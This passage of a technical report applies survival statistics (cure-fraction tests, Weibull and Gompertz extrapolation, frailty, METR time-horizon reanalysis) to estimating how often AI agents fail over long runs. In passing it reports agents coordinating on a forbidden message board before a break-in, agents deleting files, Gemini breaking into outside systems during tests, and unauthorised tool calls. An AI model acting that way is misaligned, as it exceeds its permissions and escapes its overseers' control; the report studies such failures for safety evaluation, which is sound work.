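In the ten-run example, the last failure came at hour 12 and observation ended at hour 20, a gap of 8 hours. The 8 hours before the last failure, from hour 4 to hour 12, contain two failures, at hours 5 and 12. This gives a p-value of 0.8^10, or 0.107, which is too high to conclude from the test that the window was long enough. If the six clean runs had continued to hour 24 without failing, the stretch would begin at hour 0 and include all three failures, and the p-value would drop to 0.7^10, or 0.028. With only four more hours of observation, an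 analyst who followed the test would conclude that 69% of runs never fail, even if a counter in the agent's software would make all of those runs fail at hour 30.

No number of extra runs fixes this. The test works only if the kinds of failure still to come also show up during the window, right until its end, and delayed failures do not. The two-agent proof implies that every test has this weakness unless it assumes something about what happens after the window.

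The test has problems even without delayed failures. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) reports that Maller and Zhou found their own test could wrongly declare follow-up sufficient more often than its nominal error rate. It also cites work by Klebanov and Yakovlev, who found that lengthening the follow-up does not consistently move the result in one direction. Maller and Zhou later proposed a modified test, but its error rate was well above the nominal one, especially with longer follow-up, in simulations reported in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2023).

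Xie and colleagues' test presumes that follow-up was sufficient and looks for evidence that it was not. In the hardest of their simulated settings with a Weibull curve, 30% of subjects were cured, and the test detected insufficient follow-up in only 13% of samples of 400 and 94% of samples of 1,800. With a few hundred runs, then, a failure to detect insufficient follow-up can be very weak evidence that follow-up was sufficient. *Testing for Sufficient Follow-Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2026) advises presuming insufficient follow-up when in doubt, because wrongly assuming that it was sufficient has worse consequences, and this is surely the right default for a safety claim.

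Yuen and Musta also relax the condition. Patients can relapse after 20 years, so they doubt that a time exists after which an event is impossible. They call follow-up *practically sufficient* if only a small share ε of eventual failures, such as 1%, would come after the window. Their test assumes that the density of onset times, meaning the share of all runs that fail per hour, never rises in the tail. The analyst must also name a time τ* by which practically all failures would be over. If more than a share ε of them came between τ and τ*, the density at τ would have to be at least

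εp / (τ* − τ),

where p is the share of runs that ever fail. An observed density clearly below this value is evidence of practically sufficient follow-up.

Suppose 20% of runs fail by hour 10 and the evaluators are sure that none would fail after hour 100. With ε at 1%, the value is 0.01 × 0.2/90, or about one failure in the final hour for every 45,000 runs. Evaluators would need tens of thousands of runs to show that the true rate was lower. Even then, they would have assumed that no failure mode starts late, because they chose hour 100 as the limit and a density that never rises.

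### Correcting for a short window

Other methods estimate how many failures are missing because the window was too short. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the tails of distributions. Their method compares failures in successive stretches of time, each longer than the one before by the same factor.

Suppose the factor is two, the window is 10 hours, and 10% of runs fail by hour 2.5, another 12% by hour 5, and another 6% by hour 10. The curve ends at 0.72. The share of runs that failed halved between the last two stretches, so the method assumes that it will keep halving: 3% between hours 10 and 20, 1.5% between hours 20 and 40, and so on. These add up to 6%, which lowers the estimated never-failing fraction from 0.72 to 0.66. In general, if shares A and B of the runs fail in the last two stretches, the correction is B²/(A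 − B).

This pattern is typical of heavy-tailed distributions, in which late failures become rare only slowly. For lighter tails, a class that includes the Weibull, log-normal and gamma distributions, Xie and colleagues use a correction that compares stretches of equal length. Of the same runs, 22% failed in the first five hours and 6% in the next five, so the same formula gives a correction of 2.25% and an estimate of 0.70. The difference between 0.66 and 0.70 comes entirely from our assumption about the tail.

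More runs would make either estimate more precise but not necessarily more accurate. If the window stays fixed, the estimate settles on a value that reaches the true fraction only as the window approaches the longest possible onset time. With heavy tails there is no longest onset time, and *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2019) states that its estimates reach the true values only as the window grows without limit. The developer with 300 clean runs can't use these corrections, because with no failures A and B are both zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

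#### How much longer to observe

Instead of correcting the estimate, evaluators could ask how much more observation they need. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-Up Time*, fit a mixture model with a Weibull curve for the uncured group. They then calculate when that curve will have fallen to a chosen tolerance ε:

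t = b (−ln ε)^(1/a),

where a and b are the Weibull shape and scale (k and s in this report's table of hazard shapes).

They applied this to 30,743 men with prostate cancer, followed for at most 6.9 years, of whom 2,350 died of the disease. The observed survival curve ended at 82.6%, but the fitted model gave a cured fraction of 76.9%. According to the fitted curve, about 31% of the men who would eventually die of the cancer were still alive when observation ended. The study would need 5.8 more years for that share to fall to 10%, and 20.2 more years for it to fall to 0.5%. The researchers treated deaths from other causes as censored, which also assumes that men who died of something else had the same cancer risk as the rest.

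The calculation is useful because it makes the tolerance explicit, but it derives the required time from the tail, which nobody has observed. It is least reliable when the window is short. In one set of simulations, the true requirement for a 5% tolerance was 3.1 time units, and observation stopped at 2 at the latest. With 100 subjects, three-quarters of them cured, the estimates averaged 6.8 with a standard deviation of 19.7. These simulations used the correct Weibull shape, which no evaluator can count on having.

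#### Six cancer trials, analysed twice

Studies that continue after an early analysis show how well these models work in practice. In *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up*, Othus, Bansal and colleagues (2020) fitted mixture cure models to data from six leukaemia trials run by SWOG, a cancer research network. For each trial, they used the data available when the results first came out, and then data with longer follow-up.

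The early estimate of mean survival was higher than the later one in four of the six trials, lower in one, and nearly the same in one. Six trials are too few to tell how often early estimates are too high, and the later data are also incomplete. Still, a simple correction, such as always lowering the early estimate, is hard to defend because it would have made one of the six worse. The four high estimates are what we would expect if the models counted some patients as cured who later died.

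Othus and colleagues were estimating mean survival, which depends heavily on the unobserved tail, like the mean onset time in the ten-run example.

### From the evaluation to deployment

Every bound and estimate so far assumes that runs in deployment have the same hazard as runs in the evaluation. If they don't, the developer doesn't know S(10) for the customer's runs either, so even the rule that S(100) is at most S(10) no longer provides a numerical bound on S(100) for those runs.

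The time limit can change the hazard. An agent that knows it has 10 hours may rush at the end, or may never start a risky clean-up that it would attempt if it had 100 hours. The hazard at hour 5 would then differ between a 10-hour run and a 100-hour run. Bouke points out that the estimate is still valid for the time limit used in the evaluation, provided the evaluators fixed that limit in advance. Applying the estimate to a different limit requires a model of how the hazard changes with the time remaining. Evaluators can check for this effect by giving some runs a longer limit and comparing the curves over the hours that both groups share.

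The mix of tasks matters too. During the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, agents coordinated on a message board that they were not supposed to have. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Suppose deletions followed the same ratio, and 2% of the developer's tasks were impossible but 20% of the customer's were. The customer's average failure rate would be about five times the developer's. If the developer has separate curves for each kind of task, it can reweight them to match the customer's mix:

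S(t) = Σ wⱼ Sⱼ(t), for t up to τ,

where wⱼ is the share of the customer's tasks that are of kind j. Reweighting works only for kinds of task that the evaluation included.

Settings can have a similar effect. In OpenAI's data, as Bouke reads them from a chart, almost no agents used the message board at the three lowest reasoning-effort settings, and about 7% did at the highest. An evaluation at low effort would have recorded almost none of this behaviour. An agent's beliefs about its surroundings can also matter. Google's Gemini broke into outside systems three times during tests, and each time it stopped once it recognised the target was real.

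Finally, the customer's permissions may be looser than the developer's, which raises b in the product a × b. Bouke discusses an extreme case, a study that found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs. The environment blocked the forbidden tools, so on his reading the study could not have recorded a violation. If a customer's system leaves those tools open, the 840 runs are no evidence that the AI will avoid them, even in the first hour.

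## Extending a fitted curve past the data

Fitting a curve requires failures, and the developer's 300 clean runs contain none. Suppose a second developer tests another agent in 1,000 runs of 10 hours each. Ten runs end with a deleted file, at hours 0.8, 1.2, 2.1, 3.0, 4.2, 5.2, 6.1, 7.3, 8.4 and 9.5, and the other 990 reach hour 10 without a failure. The customer again asks about hour 100. This developer can fit a Weibull curve to the ten failure times, extend it and read off S(100).

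### From ten early failures to hour 100

When failures are rare, the fit is simple enough to do by hand. Let m be the cumulative hazard at the end of the window, so that the Weibull curve becomes H(t) = m(t/τ)^k. Nearly all N runs reach τ, and together they contribute about −Nm to the log-likelihood. Adding the hazard factors for d failures at times tᵢ gives

ln L ≈ d ln m − Nm + d ln k − (k − 1) Σ ln(τ/tᵢ) + a constant.

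Setting the derivatives with respect to m and k to zero gives

m = d/N, and k = d / Σ ln(τ/tᵢ).

The estimate of m depends only on the number of runs that failed, d, and the estimate of k depends only on when they failed. The second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to k is −d/k², so the standard error of k is about k/√d.

For the ten failures, the sum is 9.97, which gives k = 1.00 with a standard error of 0.32. Since m is 0.01, the forecast for H(100) is 0.01 × 10^1.00, or 0.10, and S(100) is about 0.90.

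The earliest failures have the most influence on this forecast. The failure at hour 0.8 supplies a quarter of the sum, and the one at hour 9.5 supplies half a percent. If the first failure had come 43 minutes sooner, k would drop to 0.82 and H(100) to 0.065. If the last failure had come an hour sooner, H(100) would barely change. Early failures have this much influence on a forecast about hour 100 because the forecast is based on the assumption that one curve describes the whole run.

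An error in k has a larger effect the further the forecast extends past the data. At c times the window, H(cτ) = m·c^k, so overestimating k by 0.3 multiplies the forecast by c^0.3. With ten failures and k near 1, the 95% interval for k extends 0.62 either side of the estimate. At ten times the window, that changes the forecast by a factor of 10^0.62, or 4.2, in either direction. Uncertainty in k alone therefore puts H(100) between 0.024 and 0.42, and S(100) between 0.98 and 0.66. Including the uncertainty in m raises the factor to 4.7.

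The table gives the factor from k alone, when k is near 1.

| Failures observed | Forecast at 2 times the window | At 10 times | At 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.2 | 14 | 180 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The developer needs four times as many failures to halve the error in k. Reducing the factor at hour 100 to two would take about 42 failures, or 4,200 runs of this agent. The top row is only a rough guide, because the standard error is unreliable with so few failures. With three failures and an estimate of 1 for k, the formula gives an interval that starts below zero, while an exact calculation gives 0.21 to 2.41.

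### The same ten failures under another curve

All these intervals assume the Weibull form is right. Latimer and Adler (2022), in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*, list six curves that health economists commonly fit. One is the *Gompertz*, h(t) = a·exp(bt), in which the hazard changes by the same percentage every hour. When the Gompertz is fitted to the ten failures, its hazard falls by 2.6% an hour. Its log-likelihood differs from the Weibull's by 0.03, far too little to prefer either.

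| Curve | Estimate of S(100) | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| Weibull | 0.90 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| Gompertz | 0.96 | 0 to 0.99 |

The Gompertz range is so wide because ten failures in 10 hours are compatible with a hazard that either shrinks or grows by about a fifth every hour. After 100 hours, the growing hazard would be more than 100 million times its initial level. Few people would believe that of a software agent, but they would be relying on what they know about agents, because the ten failures don't rule it out.

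The choice of curves to compare also matters. While failures are rare, a log-logistic curve with slope β is almost the same as a Weibull curve with k = β. Here the log-logistic curve gives an S(100) of 0.91. A developer who tried only those two would have seen them agree closely and might have felt reassured.

### Fitting curves to METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons raise the same problem on a larger scale, and several analysts have publicly debated which curve to fit. The data record whether AIs passed or failed tasks that take humans different amounts of time. They don't record when a failure began, so a "hazard" fitted to them compares different tasks instead of following one run.

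Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* drew constant-hazard curves over METR's results for six agents. He judged that they fit about as well as METR's log-logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. With only one parameter, any one horizon determines the others, and he calculated that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is reasonably close to the predicted third. No comparable measurement existed at 99%.

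A constant hazard fit the results of the humans who attempted the tasks less well. About half succeeded on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, about 6% would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. Ord said that differences in ability among the people might explain this, and he called for a formal comparison of the curves.

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves and found a shape parameter k below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most capable ones. A k below 1 need not mean that the hazard falls within any task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same result, as Zhao shows. Hamilton then compared the Weibull with METR's logistic curve, and each fit better for seven models. The two curves gave nearly the same horizons at success rates from 20% to 80% and differed only in the tails. He estimated that telling them apart where failures are very rare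 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks.

In February, Ord accepted that the constant hazard was probably wrong, which matters a lot for estimates at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies less than 40 seconds. The twentyfold gap between the Weibull and log-logistic 99% horizons remains, and Ord slightly prefers the Weibull only because he finds it more plausible in advance.

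Thomas Kwa of METR thinks that fitting a 99% horizon requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The rule of three gives the same number for a 1% upper limit on the failure rate. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### At the edge of the task suite

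Long tasks are a different problem, because METR has few of them and none over 30 hours. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), Alexander Barry of METR fitted eleven alternatives to the standard curve, including a Weibull, several variants of the logistic, and methods that assume no formula. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 12 hours. Estimates of its 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and estimates of its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

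Barry also tested the curves by cross-validation. He left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks, and checked its predictions for the family he had left out. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. The Weibull and most of the other logistic curves performed similarly to one another. This is a good test of how well the curves predict new tasks of familiar lengths, but it can't test predictions for 100-hour tasks because the data included none.

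Like the ten failures, one of Barry's experiments shows that results on short tasks can move the estimate of a long horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which forces the logistic curve to slope gently. Barry edited the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better but let the curve drop more steeply, so its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

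The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of curve. When Barry removed the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks on which it had done well. He also suspects that METR overestimates the length of many of its longest tasks, and calculates that correcting for this could lower the horizon by 25% to 40%. This correction is also an extrapolation, because he adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extends the trend back to zero noise. He warns against putting much weight on the result.

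Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, improved on the best of these curves. They modeled a task's difficulty as a flexible curve of the time it takes humans, with the same curve for all 26 AI systems in the data. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes because tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Their two models scored better than Barry's common-slope logistic on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the gain came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

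So a clearly better fit in the middle of the range changed little at the edge. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. The relationship is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which is evidence that it can bend.

Newer models have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Two of METR's three later figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 hours and over 270 hours, are well above that limit.

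*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software business, follows METR's rule and leaves out models with time horizons above 16 hours. It then extends the trend line to tasks of 2,000 hours, and describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast that products will be replaced. The rule keeps unreliable numbers out of the fit, but it also removes the highest values, which tends to make the trend look slower than it is. The removed values are in effect right-censored, since they show only that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours.

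Extending a trend across release dates is as uncertain as extending a curve across task lengths. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data, and all four fit about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the 50% horizon reaches 125 years in July 2032 on average, while with one form of accelerating growth it reaches that length in December 2029. A third curve levels off and almost never reaches 125 years.

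### What happened when longer follow-up arrived

Medicine has a longer record of such forecasts, and some have been checked against later data. A cancer trial may end while many patients are still alive, but health services have to decide whether a drug is worth its price over a patient's lifetime. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) therefore accepts survival curves extended beyond the trial.

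Latimer and Adler give an example of how much the results depend on the choice of curve. For the drug pembrolizumab in advanced oesophageal cancer, the NICE committee considered four approaches credible. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years per person, and the cost per quality-adjusted life year was twice as high under the most pessimistic approach as under the most optimistic.

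*A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (2018) checked survival forecasts for cancer immunotherapies. In ten appraisals, researchers could compare the manufacturer's original curve with later results from the same trial, which added 18 months of data on average. In the main comparison, made halfway through the added period, the forecasts were 1.9 percentage points too low on average, and individual errors ranged from 9.2 points too low to 4.6 too high. Seven forecasts were too low or almost exactly right, and three were too high.

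This is a fairly good record, but several features limit what an AI developer can learn from it. The forecasts reached only a short way past the data. In the appraisal with the longest follow-up, the original data ended at month 47 and the main comparison was at month 60, about 1.3 times the window. The customer is asking about a point about ten times the window. Five of the eleven manufacturers in the full review also used data from outside their trials to adjust their long-term estimates. The one forecast made without any survival data from the trial was the furthest off.

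The early and later Kaplan–Meier curves for the same trial differed by up to 9.6 percentage points where the original data ended, because few patients had been followed that far. An analyst who fits a model closely to the end of such a curve may be fitting noise.

Extrapolation also worked well in a larger study of lung cancer. *Estimating the lifelong health impact and financial burdens* extended survival curves for more than 40,000 patients from the first 7 years of follow-up to 13 years. Its estimates of mean survival were 1.3% to 7.7% too high. But mean survival was only 15 to 27 months, so most of the area under these curves lay well within the first 7 years. The mean is easy to forecast when most of the events have already happened, but the second developer has seen only 1% of runs fail.

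More data can also change which curve fits best. *Health Technology Reassessment* refitted the results of a melanoma trial once five years of follow-up were available. The Gompertz became the best-fitting shape for one of the four curves, which described how long patients on the drug ipilimumab lived without their disease getting worse.

Nobody knows how typical these results are, because most forecasts are never checked against later data. *Prevalence of Immature Survival Data for Anticancer Drugs* found that 57 (56%) of NICE's cancer drug recommendations from 2018 to 2022 relied on immature survival data. For 22 of these, NICE placed the drug in a special fund that requires a later review. It reappraised only one of the other 35 with updated survival data.

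### The practice that resulted

Latimer and Adler recommend fitting several models and judging each by its fit to the trial data and the credibility of its forecast. To judge credibility, analysts should check the forecast against longer data from other trials or patient registries, how the drug works, and what doctors expect. They should also report the hazard each model implies. A customer can infer little about where an S(100) of 0.66 came from, but an engineer who sees a hazard growing by a fifth every hour can say whether any known cause would do that.

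A more flexible curve does not replace this work. Latimer and Adler explain that spline models, which join several curves together, can fit a complicated hazard during the trial, but after the last observation they continue as a standard Weibull, log-normal or log-logistic curve unless the analyst adds outside information. If the hazard is rising when the trial ends, the model extends the rise. The hazard was still rising for Llama and Devstral when the marshmallow episodes ended.

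Outside data can greatly improve an extrapolation. *survextrap* (2023), which presents a software package for such forecasts, estimates mean survival over 20 years from a trial with 5 years of data. The trial alone gives an estimate of 5.1 years, with an interval from 3.8 to 7.1. Adding registry data on similar patients raises the estimate to 5.8 years and more than halves the interval's width. *A simulation and case study to evaluate the extrapolation performance* (2025) found that even moderately biased outside data gave better forecasts than the trial alone. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent may be deployment logs from an earlier version that worked for days at a time.

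Analysts can also hide part of their data and try to predict it. *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data* (Bakker, Thielen and colleagues, 2023) artificially shortened the follow-up of patients with multiple myeloma. *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts* (Bullement, Willis and colleagues, 2020) fitted curves to four successive versions of the data from one trial.

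The second developer could run the same check on the ten failures by fitting each curve to the five from before hour 5 and forecasting the total by hour 10. The Weibull forecast is 10.3 failures and the Gompertz forecast is 7.8, while the actual number was 10. Chance typically moves a count of ten by about three either way, so the check doesn't show which curve is better. It would expose a badly wrong curve, but it only tests a forecast to twice the length of the fitted window.

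### Why a good fit is weak evidence about the tail

A fit score measures how probable a curve makes the observed data, so it weights each cause of failure by how often that cause appears in the evaluation window. A cause that will dominate later may rarely appear during the evaluation.

Suppose the second developer runs the agent 100,000 times instead of 1,000, and the agent has two causes of failure. The first has a constant hazard of 0.0009 per hour. The second has a hazard that rises over time, following a Weibull curve with k = 3, and its cumulative hazard is 0.001 at hour 10. About 1,000 runs fail within the window, about 100 of them from the second cause.

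A single Weibull curve with k = 1.07 fits these failures well. Its log-likelihood is on average about 1.6 below the true model's, less than the 1.9 difference that the usual test for one extra parameter requires. With so many failures, the interval for H(100) is narrow, from 0.10 to 0.14. The developer would tell the customer that about 11% of runs will fail by hour 100.

The true cumulative hazard at hour 100, H(100), is 1.09, so about 66% of runs will fail by then. The constant cause contributes 0.09, and the rising cause contributes 1, having grown a thousandfold since hour 10. The rising cause therefore accounts for more than nine-tenths of the hazard at hour 100, though it produced a tenth of the failures used to fit the curve.

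## Telling a falling hazard from differences between runs

Suppose half of an agent's runs have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.001 per hour. No run becomes safer as it goes on, but the average hazard among the surviving runs still falls, because the high-hazard runs tend to fail earlier and the low-hazard runs make up a growing share of those that remain.

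| Hour | Share of survivors that are prone | Hazard among survivors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.028 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.013 |
| 30 | 5% | 0.006 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.0017 |

The hazard among surviving runs can fall, as it does in the last column, whether the hazard within each run falls, stays constant or rises. The last column alone therefore doesn't show that the agent becomes less likely to fail after its first day or two. How the hazard changes within a run affects how the customer should use the agent. If the hazard falls within each run, restarting the agent brings back the dangerous early hours. If each task has its own constant hazard, restarting the agent on the same task changes nothing. If the hazard rises within each run, restarting helps.

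### Frailty

Statisticians call an unobserved difference in proneness *frailty*. In the usual model, a run's hazard is Z × h(t), where Z is the run's frailty and averages 1 over all runs at the start. The hazard h(t) and the cumulative hazard H(t) then belong to a run of average proneness. If Z follows a gamma distribution with variance θ, the hazard among survivors is

h(t) / (1 + θH(t)).

Averaging the survival probability exp(−ZH(t)) over all values of Z gives (1 + θH(t))^(−1/θ). The formula above is minus the derivative of the logarithm of this average. The formula's denominator grows with time because H(t) does, and it grows faster when runs differ more. The demographers Vaupel, Manton and Stallard introduced this model in a 1979 paper on human mortality.

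The average hazard among surviving runs can fall even while every run's own hazard rises. If θ is 2 and the hazard of an average run rises steadily, as h(t) = 0.002t, then every run's hazard quadruples between hour 25 and hour 100, but the average hazard among survivors drops from 0.022 to 0.0095.

The hidden rise may also become visible later. If the hazard of the sturdy runs in the two-group example starts at zero and rises by 0.0001 every hour, the hazard among survivors falls until about hour 46, as the prone runs fail, and then climbs. Evaluators who stop at hour 40 would only see it fall, from 0.05 to 0.006, but by hour 100 it would be back up to 0.01.

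A mix of runs with constant hazards can produce a falling average hazard but never a rising one, because the runs most prone to failure leave first. A rising average is therefore better evidence about what happens within runs than a falling one. In the marshmallow experiment, the second rise in risk for Llama and Devstral means the hazard rose within at least some episodes.

When evaluators have recorded how runs differ, they can plot a separate hazard curve for each group. In Bogdanov and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, so the early spike in the combined hazard came mainly from other models. The hazard probably fell after the spike in part because the most impulsive combinations of model and persona had already failed.

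Differences between tasks can be just as large. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only properties of a software task that are fixed before the agent starts. Given one task that the agent solved and one that it failed, the predictor ranks them correctly 84% of the time. That is within the range reported for systems that closely monitor the agent as it works. A monitor that seems to detect a run going wrong may therefore be detecting that the task is hard.

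Frailty that belongs to the task makes the times from different runs of that task related, because every run shares it. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) uses such a model for the time agents take to complete tasks. The agents' times are independent once the task's frailty is known, but until then a slow result for one agent suggests a hard task for the next. Frailty that belongs to a single run, such as a bad plan chosen by chance in the first minute, doesn't relate one run's time to another's. With one onset time per run and no other information, evaluators can't separate this kind of frailty from a hazard that changes over time.

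### What METR's curves leave open

Ord and Hamilton both took the shape of METR's time-horizon curve as a sign that the hazard falls as a task goes on. In a preprint dated November 2026, Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because it combines tasks that may differ in frailty.

In Zhao's model, a task that takes a human t minutes has the cumulative hazard Z × (t/s)^k, where Z is the task's frailty and k is the Weibull shape within each task. The hazard falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. METR's curve is the average of exp(−Z(t/s)^k) over tasks of length t, and it has the log-logistic form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the slope.

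Zhao proves that for every k at or above β, some distribution of frailty reproduces this curve exactly, and that for k below β, none does. The limit is one-sided because selection from mixing tasks can make a hazard look as if it falls faster or rises more slowly than it does, but not the reverse. So if β is 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, but if β is above 1, it must be rising.

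Published horizons are enough for a quick check, because β is at most 1 when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was almost exactly a quarter. Within this model, that suggests a hazard that is constant, rising, or falling only very slightly.

A k above β requires a frailty distribution in which some tasks are so prone to failure that the average of Z is infinite. Those tasks affect the curve mainly at very short lengths, where there are few or no data, so trimming the extremes would leave nearly the same curve over the range that METR tested.

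### What a second run adds

Running the same task twice provides the missing information. For a task with frailty Z, one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), so both runs succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). The second run doubles the cumulative hazard, as would making the task 2^(1/k) times as long for a single run. Averaged over tasks, the probability that two runs both succeed at length t therefore equals the probability that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. On an axis where each unit is a doubling of task length, the curve for two runs is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k toward shorter tasks.

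Zhao's example has β = 0.8. If the 50% horizon is 60 minutes, three different shapes within the task give the same single-run curve but different results for pairs of runs.

| k | Hazard within each task | One run succeeds at 60 minutes | Two runs both succeed at 60 minutes | Length at which both succeed half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | Falls | 50% | 33% | 25 minutes |
| 1 | Constant | 50% | 36% | 30 minutes |
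| 2 | Rises | 50% | 43% | 42 minutes |

Pairs of runs agree more often when k is larger because a steep hazard within each task can produce such a gentle overall curve only if the tasks differ a lot. At one extreme, if the agent always solves half of the 60-minute tasks and never solves the rest, both runs succeed on half of the tasks.

Zhao shows that if the average hazard within a task never rises, the shift is at least one doubling, whether or not the hazard is Weibull. A shift clearly below one doubling is therefore evidence against the assumption that the average hazard never rises, which would let the first developer promise the customer an S(100) of 0.904.

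### The reanalysis

METR's data contain many sets of repeated runs. Nguyen and Fithian had noticed that 83% of these sets were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao used METR's two public releases, which cover 170 and 228 tasks, to estimate 1/k for each model with enough repeated runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

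A 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1 would indicate a falling hazard. Zhao found no such interval in more than 600 combinations of model and method. These combinations reuse the same runs, so they provide much less evidence than 600 separate tests would. Zhao treats the result as a failure to find a falling hazard, not as evidence against one.

An interval entirely below 1 would indicate a rising hazard. The table shows how many frontier models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) had such an interval.

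| Data used | First release | Second release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks and all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches of runs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The five models in the first release were o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Estimates of 1/k for these models ranged from 0.24 to 0.45, or a k of about 2 to 4. For o3 and GPT-5, the slope of the single-run curve was already slightly above 1, so repeated runs added less.

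The last row is the main reason for doubt. METR measured how long people took on some tasks and estimated it for others. In the second release, the sign of a rising hazard disappears for all ten frontier models when Zhao keeps only the measured tasks, and for all six that could be analysed on the estimated tasks alone. Across all models in that release, the median 1/k was 0.66 with both kinds of task, 0.78 with only measured tasks and 0.98 with only estimated tasks. The models in the three groups differ slightly, but a combined figure lower than both of the others is suspicious. Combining the two kinds of task may have created part of the apparent rise. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible explanations, and can't tell which applies.

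Another analysis of the same data gives a similar average. Zhao cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon. In Zhao's model, that ratio corresponds to 1/k of about 0.6.

#### The assumptions

Reading k as a shape within the task depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a long task behaves like a short one continued, so an eight-hour task carries the same risk in its first hour as a one-hour task of equal frailty. METR's data can't test this because each task has only one length. Tasks might instead get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a human. An eight-hour task might require an idea that no one-hour task needs, and an agent without that idea would be at high risk of failing from the first minute. Such tasks could produce a k above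 1 even if no agent became more likely to fail as it worked.

Runs of the same task must also be independent given the task's frailty. If a server problem makes several runs fail together, their outcomes agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard appears to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. A direct test found no clear excess agreement within batches, but the test is weak. In simulations, it detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

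The estimates assume that frailty has the same distribution for short and long tasks, and that the choice of which tasks to repeat doesn't change this. In one of Zhao's examples, where harder long tasks are more likely to enter the analysis, the estimated shift is 1.14 when the true shift is 1. The estimates also assume that the single-run curve is log-logistic. Random errors in the human times would usually increase 1/k, making a rising hazard harder to find.

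Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. The shift takes one line of algebra, so readers can verify it themselves. The reanalysis involves many more choices, so it would benefit from independent replication.

METR's curves do not justify assuming that the hazard falls during a run, and the repeated runs give some reason to suspect the opposite. Neither gives the customer a number for hour 100, because neither records when failures began.

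### Misaligned messages over a simulated year

Some studies observe the agent's behaviour as time passes, so they don't need the prefix assumption. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulation in which AI agents, usually four, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, and the simulation removes any agent that fails to pay for ten days in a row. The agents can email each other, and their instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception.

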